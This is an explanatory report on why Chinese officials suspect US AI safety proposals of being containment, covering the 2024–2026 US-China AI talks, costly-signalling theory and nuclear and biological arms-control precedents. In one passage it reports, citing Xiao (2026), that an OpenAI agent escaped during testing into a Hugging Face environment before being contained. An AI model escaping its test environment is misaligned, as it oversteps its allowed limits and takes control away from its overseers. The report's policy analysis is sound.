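# Costly signals Western governments could send to show China that AI risk proposals are not containment

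## Why Chinese officials suspect AI safety proposals, and the talks held so far

The United States and China are home to the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and since 2024 their governments have met several times to discuss the technology's dangers. The talks have produced some general statements and a planned channel for emergencies. Many Chinese officials and experts suspect that American proposals on AI safety are meant as containment, a policy of holding back another country's growth in power, rather than to reduce a danger both countries share.

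The simplest reason for suspicion is that the country that restricts China's access to advanced computer chips also asks China to accept limits on AI in the name of safety. A government might do both because it cares about safety or because it only wants to stay ahead. An observer in Beijing cannot tell which from the measures alone, because a single measure can both slow a rival and reduce a common danger. The suspicion has more force against a halt to training new models in both countries, which would preserve the leading country's lead, than against a common ceiling somewhat above the best current models, which would give the other country time to catch up.

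### The technology and the rules

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. American frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Developers train a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards.

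OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights secret. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. No government can recall weights after their release, so a danger in one country's open-weight model is a danger everywhere. Open models can also benefit people in other countries. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts a case in which an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

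Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run such models, and many of the best come from the American company Nvidia. Export controls are government rules that require a licence to send goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods. Some of the rules also cover goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

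### Grounds for the suspicion

The broad controls on AI chips for China date from October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay highly critical of the policy, describes how they expanded. BIS first changed the performance thresholds for requiring a licence. It then added companies from across China's chip supply chain to the Entity List and restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment. A later rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, aimed to stop Chinese firms from obtaining restricted chips anywhere in the world. In April 2025 the US government halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier rules.

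The controls have not tightened at every step. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion framework in May 2025, though it planned a replacement. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers could still get Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but were ordering few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Still, most of the changes Chinese officials have seen over the past four years have been new restrictions.

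The Cairo Review essay also traces the idea to researchers concerned with AI safety, who had argued that governments could control dangerous AI by controlling computing hardware. The essay argues that in 2021 and 2022, American attention moved from preventing misuse by anyone to preventing misuse by China in particular, and slowing Chinese developers became a goal alongside safety. This is a critic's account, and the officials who wrote the rules would tell it differently. But if it is even roughly right, safety arguments helped produce the chip controls, and Chinese readers have some reason to be wary when they see those arguments again.

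American leaders talk openly of a race. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump told Fox News that the United States was far ahead and was going to win. He said that he wanted some guardrails on AI, but that it was hard to put them on while the two countries were competing. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces these remarks, along with an interview in which Bessent announced talks on guardrails and described the Chinese as "substantially behind us". Chinese officials could easily take a call for restraint, when paired with claims of an American lead, as an attempt to lock in that lead. The size of the lead is disputed. Xiao describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 had come to the best American models.

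The opinion article *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) is a direct statement of the suspicion. It appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the day after the US government added 80 more companies, over 50 of them based in China, to its export control list. The article says American policy comes down to one rule, "China must not lead", and that American officials label China a threat whenever it comes close to surpassing the United States in some field, then move to suppress it. Chinese diplomats use milder language, and a newspaper polemic is weak evidence of what they privately believe. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, makes the complaint more carefully, saying that the US government wants to discuss shared risks from frontier AI while it treats Chinese frontier AI as a strategic threat and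 expands sanctions and export controls.

China also wants the chip controls lifted, which gives it a reason to protest about containment whether or not it believes the complaint. Xiao also faults the Chinese government for not publishing a clear agenda of its own for the talks. Still, Chinese leaders do not reject AI safety as such, and the dispute is over who proposes the limits and on what terms. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, and for early warning and emergency response systems.

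### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments should bring experts together to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A US official told reporters beforehand that the talks would stick to risk and safety and would not aim at any particular deliverable, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). The Japan Times (2024) reported that the meeting lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side.

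The two governments published separate summaries, issued no joint statement and agreed on no project. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive and said that the US had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), said that China supported a leading role for the United Nations and took a stern stance on US "restrictions and pressure" in AI. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) used "suppression" where Geopolitechs used "pressure".

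Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the usual explanation for why the talks stalled. The US sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Four attendees gave a similar account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the export controls, which officials in Beijing saw as another effort to hold China back.

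The contrast between experts and diplomats is probably overstated. According to both governments, the Chinese delegation included the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator, although the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led it. The American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which issues the chip controls through BIS. This gave the Chinese side an obvious opening to raise the controls, but the US side had confined the meeting to safety and had already decided not to bargain over them. Singer thinks that decision was right and would repeat it, rejecting any "chips for safety" deal in which the United States eases controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

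The next result came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In a briefing archived by the American Presidency Project, a US official said the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement has value as a norm, but it is weak evidence about American motives because the United States gave up no chips, money or technical lead to make it, and it included no means of verification. In the same meeting, Biden told Xi that the United States would keep preventing the use of its advanced technology against its national security, which in practice meant that the export controls would stay.

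### The summits of 2026

More than two years passed between Geneva and the next official AI talks. The subject returned when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House did not formally announce the dialogue at that point. Its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), referred to a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' readouts and concludes that they meant different things by stability, with the Americans presenting a set of deals and the Chinese presenting a doctrine.

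Responsibility for the talks had also moved mainly to trade negotiators on both sides, according to a May analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. It predicted that the dialogue would lean towards export controls as a result. The trade teams at least met often, but having the same people negotiate tariffs and AI safety gives each side more reason to look for a commercial motive in the other's proposals. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that some Chinese commentators already saw such a motive. They believed the US government had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected tighter controls to follow.

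The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September 2026, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. China's Commerce Ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

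Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and the two governments announced the arrangement under different names. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese government announced the same two things in almost the same words, but called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

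The incident channel, which some have likened to the Cold War "red telephone", is the most concrete result of the talks to date. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. In mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

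In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer had recommended something similar in May, arguing that Chinese institutions such as Shanghai AI Lab had begun to run their own evaluations for extreme risks and that concern was no longer one-sided.

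On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At the level of presidents, at least, this doesn't fit the picture of an American government pressing safety limits on a reluctant China.

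The meeting's main AI result is an understanding about military decisions, which Bessent described publicly. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The narrower version would leave out many military uses of AI that fall short of a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent added that competition did not affect this agreement, but also that American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

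The September announcements had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November, but neither government appears to have reported a separate round or said whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as one. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the US hosts had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for that meeting. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the remaining business for Miami is mostly about trade: planned tariff cuts and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The two countries have also not resolved their dispute over chips.

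A US government seeking containment could have agreed to everything on this list. Talking requires few concessions, an incident channel protects both countries whatever else they intend, and the statements on nuclear weapons and military decisions do not reduce the American lead in chips and models. This doesn't prove that containment is the aim, but the talks themselves have given a Chinese official who suspected it in May 2024 little reason to change their mind. A more convincing signal would be something a government would not do if containment were its aim.

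## What makes a signal believable

Economists and political scientists have long studied how one party can prove its intentions to another when both know that it has reasons to lie. They call a government's hidden intention its type. Here the two types are a risk-reducing government, which proposes limits on AI because it fears the technology, and a containing government, which proposes them to hold China back. This is a simplification, since any actual US administration includes people with each aim and some with both.

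Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice and that sincere and insincere governments would both make, such as a declaration that AI should stay under human control. A costly signal is an act that reveals intentions because it requires a sacrifice that a sincere government would accept and an insincere one would refuse. A large sacrifice isn't enough on its own, since a government seeking containment may be willing to make it.

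### Costs that only a sincere government would pay

Suppose the US government is considering a binding limit on its own frontier developers, and that China would take its acceptance of the limit as proof of sincerity. Each type of government compares what the limit would cost it with what it would gain from being believed. Writing R for the risk-reducing government and C for the containing one, the signal separates the two when

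cost(R) < gain(R) and cost(C) > gain(C).

An example with illustrative numbers, in arbitrary units, shows how this works. The risk-reducing government gains 10 from being believed, because it wants China's cooperation against a danger it takes seriously. It loses 5 from the limit, mostly in revenue and political trouble at home, so it comes out 5 ahead and accepts. The containing government gains only 6 from being believed and loses 9 from the limit, because it gives up part of its lead, which it cares about most. It would end up 3 behind, so it refuses. If China knows these numbers, it can tell which kind of government it faces by whether the US accepts the limit.

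A limit can help China tell the two governments apart even if it costs both the same, as long as only one would accept it. If one government would accept a cost of up to 10 and the other up to 6, a limit that cost each of them 8 would separate them. China would learn nothing from a limit that cost each of them 3, which both would accept, or 12, which neither would.

That last case depends on the sincere government having more to gain from being believed, which won't always be true. A government seeking containment gets little if China responds by agreeing to limits that bind both countries. But if China slows down while American developers carry on, that government gets what it wanted, and it might value being believed more than a sincere government would. So the same American concession could be a good or poor signal depending on what the US asks for in return.

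### How much China could learn

Real signals are less clear-cut. A sincere president might fail to get a limit through Congress, and one who wants to contain China might accept a limit for domestic reasons or as a bluff. So China can only revise its estimate of how likely the US is to be sincere.

Say that China starts with a belief of 0.2, or one chance in five, that the US is sincere. A sincere government would send the signal with probability 0.6 and a containing government with probability 0.1. These numbers are also illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 100 possible US governments, 20 would be sincere, and 12 of those would send the signal. The other 80 would be containing, and 8 of those would send it. Of the 20 governments that send the signal, 12 are sincere, so China's belief should rise to 0.6. In symbols:

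(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6.

If no signal comes, China's belief that the government is sincere should fall to 0.1, because 8 of the 80 silent governments are sincere. A statement that both types would make with probability 0.9 should leave China's belief at its starting value of 0.2. Out of the same 100 governments, 18 sincere ones and 72 ones seeking containment would make the statement, and 18 out of 90 is 0.2.

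Whether a belief of 0.6 is enough depends on what China stands to lose. If p is its belief that the US is sincere, China does better by cooperating when

p × (gain from well-placed trust) > (1 − p) × (loss from misplaced trust).

If China would lose as much from misplaced trust as it would gain from well-placed trust, it should cooperate whenever p, the probability that its trust is well placed, is above 0.5, so a p of 0.6 is enough. If it would lose twice as much as it would gain, the threshold rises to about 0.67, and at 0.6 China should not cooperate. The loss could well be larger than the gain, for instance if Chinese developers paused work on a model while American ones secretly went ahead.

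A second signal could make up the difference. If it had the same probabilities as the first and was independent of it, it would raise China's belief from 0.6 to 0.9. But the two probably wouldn't be independent, because a government that was prepared to bluff once is more likely than others to bluff again. The second signal would therefore be weaker evidence than the first.

### Starting with smaller stakes

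A limit on American developers could hurt even a sincere US government if China ignored it and pulled ahead. Two countries that mean each other no harm can end up competing because neither dares to go first, which political scientists call a security dilemma. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) modelled this problem and found that such countries can reassure each other if trustworthy countries will take bigger risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

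Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present a version of Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two players choose whether to cooperate or compete, first over a smaller issue and then over a larger one, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. In the larger round, a player who cooperates alone loses 1, and both get 0 if both compete. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a partner who cooperates, while a hostile player gets the reverse. The first-round payoffs are the same numbers scaled down.

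If the first round matters too little, hostile players cooperate in it to set up a more profitable betrayal in the second. If it matters too much, benign players are too afraid to cooperate. In between, only benign players cooperate, so each side learns whether the other is benign. For this to happen with these payoffs, the stakes of the first round have to be between 40% and about 67% of those in the second if each side starts with a belief of 0.2 that the other is benign, and between 20% and 25% if that belief is 0.1.

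Kydd argues that such a range always exists, however deep the initial distrust. His argument responds to the pessimists in international relations theory, who hold that countries must always assume the worst about each other. But the range is narrow when distrust is deep, and real governments would not know exactly where it lies.

When Yoder and Haynes ran the game in a laboratory, benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's model predicts, but they cooperated significantly less often than it predicts. Low initial trust made reassurance harder even when the stakes were right.

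For AI, the model suggests starting with a step that a government pursuing containment would regret but a sincere one could survive if China did not reciprocate. A government pursuing containment probably wouldn't regret opening the planned incident channel, while a complete halt to American training would probably be too dangerous for a sincere government to try first.

### Four ways of paying

The timing of a cost matters as well as its size. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their words credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, usually because voters would punish them. Leaders can't recover a sunk cost whatever they do next, so it can show what they want but doesn't hold them to it. Tying their hands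 costs them nothing as long as they keep their word.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) points out that Fearon's two categories combine two separate questions: when the sender incurs the cost, and whether its size depends on what the sender does later. Separating them gives four kinds of cost. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | An AI example |
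|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Scrapping a half-finished training run |
| Installment | In later years | No | Funding a laboratory each year where Chinese experts can test American models |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge, backed by law, to hold American developers to a safety limit |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Placing AI chips in a third country, which may seize them if the US breaks a promise |

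Most real measures mix these kinds of signal. A law that limited American developers would tie the government's hands, since repealing it would take a public vote. It would also impose an installment cost, because the developers would lose revenue each year. However, the sender may stop paying installment costs. Congress could cut the laboratory's budget, for example, so China would have to judge whether the funding will continue.

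Tying hands is the more efficient method if the penalty for backing down is large enough. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026), which studies how a country convinces an attacker that it will fight, finds that a small penalty encourages bluffing, because a country that doesn't intend to fight loses little by pretending it will. The paper suggests that a government could instead commit in advance, by law, to a rule that assigns different visible actions to different levels of resolve. The actions themselves can then require little sacrifice, because the rule gives them their meaning.

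It is unclear how to apply this to AI. The government has to adopt the rule before it knows its own resolve, and the current administration presumably already knows its intentions. Congress could try to write such a rule for future presidents, but it would need a way to connect a president's private aims to a visible action.

### When the advantage grows or the president changes

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this theory to a more extreme fear than containment. It examines how the US could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country that expected to be trampled might start a war to prevent it. The paper does not assume that AI will ever give one country an overwhelming advantage, only that rivals might fear it.

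They identify two difficulties for any costly signal. One is the power shift, because a signal has to remain convincing after the sender has become much stronger. In the example above, the containing government refused the limit because being believed was worth 6 to it and the limit cost 9. If it later expects a decisive lead in AI, and China's trust would give it time to get there, being believed might be worth 20. It would then accept the limit, come out 11 ahead and look just like the sincere government.

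The other difficulty is that intentions can change (a "type shift"), either because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones. Suppose China puts the chance that the US is sincere at 0.6, but sees a one-in-five chance that a sincere US government will turn to containment before cooperation pays off. Ignoring changes in the other direction, the chance that the US is sincere when it matters falls to 0.48, just below the 0.5 that China needed. The next US president takes office in January 2029, and an agreement on AI would probably have to last longer than that.

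#### Why sunk costs are weak here

Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs are a poor way to show restraint. Restrained and aggressive governments both want to avoid a preventive war, but the aggressive type wants it more, because peace gives it the chance to dominate later. Suppose a war would leave the US worse off by 4 units, and domination would be worth 10 units to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. To avoid the war, the restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 4 units, and the aggressive government would accept up to 14. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one.

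The argument is persuasive when the insincere government has more to gain from being believed than the sincere one, but it doesn't make all sunk costs useless. In the earlier example, the sincere government had more to gain, and a cost of 8 to both was enough to tell them apart. With containment, either government could have more to gain.

#### Binding without revealing

In Patell and Guest's model, tying hands can work without revealing a government's intentions. If the penalty for breaking a promise is at least as large as the gain from domination, an aggressive government makes the promise and then keeps it. The rival never learns whether the government is aggressive, but it is safe either way. A limit on American developers could therefore be worth something to China even if Chinese officials still believed the motive was containment, provided the limit was hard enough to undo.

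Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties are large enough. American voters may not mind if their president breaks a promise to an adversary, particularly if the US seems to benefit. Other countries usually punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate in future, which would matter less to a country that no longer needed their cooperation.

They are somewhat more hopeful about reducible costs, because these involve material losses and don't rely on anyone's disapproval. Their main example is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the US keeps its word. Returning the deposit on a fixed date wouldn't work well, because the US could wait for the date and then break its promise. They therefore suggest housing American AI chips in another country while American companies keep using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips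 if the US broke its promise.

The deposit would have to be very large to deter a government that expected enormous gains from AI, and a government with overwhelming power might take it back. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the idea is far outside normal policy and that the US seems very unlikely to agree to it today.

The strongest measures they consider, called foreclosure guarantees, would make the feared act difficult or impossible. For instance, American developers might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them against another country even when their operator asks. If rivals could be sure of such a guarantee, they would not need to trust American intentions. But developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the US had no secret models without the restriction, that later models would keep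 it, and that harmless-looking research would not produce new weapons by another route.

Patell and Guest think no single near-term measure would be enough, so they propose combining several, including regular diplomacy and stronger congressional oversight of the use of force. Regular diplomacy would help a little with the type shift, since each meeting gives rivals new evidence about what American officials want. Patell and Guest also point out that rivals don't need to be certain. A country that is unsure whether AI can deliver an overwhelming advantage, or whether the US would abuse it, needs much less reassurance than one that is sure of both.

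Fear of conquest is harder to allay than fear of containment. A government seeking containment wants to stay ahead in chips and models, which is worth less than the power to threaten China's survival, so a smaller sacrifice might deter it from sending a false signal. China could also recover more easily from trusting a false assurance about containment, by ending its cooperation and resuming whatever it had stopped. In one respect, though, fear of containment is harder to allay. The US has not used AI to conquer anyone, but it already restricts China's access to chips, and an assurance has to overcome that evidence.

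### Experiments on whether people believe assurances

The theory describes how a rational audience should respond. A few experiments have tested how people actually respond, but the main ones used ordinary Americans and hypothetical disputes unrelated to AI.

For *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed 1,028 Americans in 2018. Participants read about a future crisis in which China demands that the US recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatens to pressure American forces if the US refuses and promises peaceful relations if it agrees. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more.

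When China was stronger, participants rated its threat 0.40 points more credible on a five-point scale, but its promise 0.18 points less credible. A record of restraint made the promise 0.34 points more credible and had no clear effect on the threat's credibility. That record also made participants about 13% less willing to resist China's demand.

These effects are modest, but they fit the problem the US faces with AI. If Chinese officials respond the same way, the American lead makes American assurances harder to believe, and a record of keeping past agreements would help. A single past episode made a difference in the experiment, so one badly timed restriction, such as the new chip controls the US announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, could also do damage.

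A government's record restrains it only if others notice when it breaks its word. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) tested this in a survey of 1,515 American adults. Participants read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half were also told that this broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

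Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16. The share who thought they would believe China fell by 18 percentage points, while the share for Japan fell by 5, which was not statistically significant. People seem to judge a rival more harshly than an ally for the same behaviour. If that holds in China too, a broken American promise on AI would damage America's reputation there, and the prospect of that damage is what makes tying hands believable.

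But the penalty may be narrow. Takei also asked whether participants supported the country's change of policy, would work with its government, and trusted its government and its citizens. Only three of the eight results on these questions showed a significant drop, and none showed that China suffered more than Japan. The experiment also did not test whether the prospect of such a penalty makes people believe a promise. The evidence on voters at home is mixed as well. Takei cites two earlier experiments in which Americans disapproved of a leader who broke a promise of peace, and a failed attempt to replicate one of them.

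Quek compared the four kinds of cost directly in a study of 1,707 American adults, though the study tested threats rather than assurances. Participants read that one country had threatened war over a piece of territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Each participant saw only one kind of cost at one level.

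| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tying hands, the large cost made the threat more credible than no cost, but the small cost did not. For installment costs, even the large cost was not significantly better than none. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. Quek suggests that people may find it especially natural to expect someone to act in the way that gets their money back.

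People may also be less swayed by costly signals when they have something to lose themselves. In an earlier set of experiments by Quek, one player could pay a sunk cost to back up a threat. Players with more reason to fight were more likely to pay, so paying was informative, but their opponents were no more likely to back down when they saw it.

In Quek's survey, small costs of three of the four kinds earned no measurable trust. This gives some reason to doubt that a small American concession on AI would earn even a small amount of Chinese trust, though it would be risky to apply results about threats directly to promises.

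## What self-imposed limits achieved in nuclear and biological arms control

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The researchers expect rivals to object in the same way to any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

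In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme for countries to share civilian nuclear technology under strict rules. Mao Zedong considered it hypocritical, imperialist propaganda, according to Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. But after relations improved in the 1970s, Chinese scientists were eager to learn from American nuclear laboratories.

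Later leaders sometimes tried limiting their own countries or giving away useful technology. Five of these attempts have known outcomes, unlike the hypothetical crises in survey experiments. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and each outcome has more than one possible explanation.

### Inspectors in American nuclear plants, 1967

In the 1960s, American and Soviet diplomats were drafting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would require countries without nuclear weapons never to acquire them and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to their civilian nuclear plants. The inspections, called safeguards, check that nobody diverts material to make bombs. Countries that already had nuclear weapons would not have to admit inspectors. Several governments complained that this discriminated against their nuclear industries (Hibbs 2013, *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*).

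In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson replied that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He said that once the treaty's safeguards applied, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance.

The offer did almost no harm to American security, since everyone knew the United States made bombs and its weapons plants would stay closed to inspectors. The burden would fall on American nuclear companies, which would face the same inspections as their foreign competitors. The offer was therefore a fitting answer to the complaint that the treaty was meant to handicap foreign industries, because a government with that aim would have given away part of its advantage by making it.

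Six weeks later, in *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Johnson (1968) announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would submit a complete draft with an agreed article on safeguards. The treaty opened for signature that July and entered into force in March 1970, according to the Nuclear Museum. It is hard to say how much the offer contributed. The declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* document a long struggle over the safeguards article, and objections that inspections of American plants could not have resolved. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons because of China and Pakistan, and Brazil's government wanted freedom to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. Johnson's offer could only win over governments that objected mainly to the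 unfairness.

All five recognised nuclear powers eventually signed voluntary agreements with the IAEA. The American and British agreements allow inspectors roughly the access that Johnson promised, while the Chinese, French and Russian ones allow less. But the IAEA has inspected very little in any of these countries. Hibbs attributes this mainly to cost, because it is hardly worth paying to check for secret diversion in a country that openly makes bombs. In the 1990s the IAEA calculated that covering all civilian nuclear activities in the nuclear powers would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 2013 some governments were still asking for wider inspections for the sake of fairness.

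Johnson's offer is the closest precedent for an American government accepting limits on its own AI developers. An AI version would be more useful in one respect. An American model could itself cause the accidents that the rules are meant to prevent, so testing it would improve safety as well as fairness. But an AI law could easily repeat both weaknesses of Johnson's offer by exempting national security work and failing to fund inspections.

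### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely and restricted American research on them to defence. In the same statement, Nixon (1969) endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty against biological warfare, but wanted to clarify its text to ensure the necessary safeguards. He also promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the first use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

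The United States destroyed its biological weapons over the next few years. This was a sunk cost, but a fairly small one, because Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons had much military value for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries might copy a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it set up no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the treaty and then greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992.

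Ken Alibek, who had helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation of such weapons and assumed that American work was continuing in secret. Alibek is a single witness, writing long afterwards, and Soviet leaders might have wanted the weapons anyway. Still, his account is plausible, because the Americans could show that they had destroyed their known stocks but couldn't prove that they had no hidden laboratory.

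American officials had the same difficulty in reverse. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a declassified document published by the State Department, President Ronald Reagan repeated his December 1985 finding that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. He was right, but he could not prove it without inspections, and the Soviet programme continued.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–87

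Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the idea as propaganda. According to Time magazine, it began to listen in December, when Gorbachev wrote to Reagan offering to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating if both countries stopped testing. The Soviet government had refused such inspections for 25 years.

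The Soviet nuclear test moratorium was an installment cost, because Soviet weapons designers gave up more tests every month while American ones carried on. Gorbachev extended it repeatedly, and in August 1986 he extended it to the end of the year. A State Department spokesman answered that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*). Two days after the announcement, the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts judged in a now-declassified analysis that Gorbachev was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States (FBIS, 1986).

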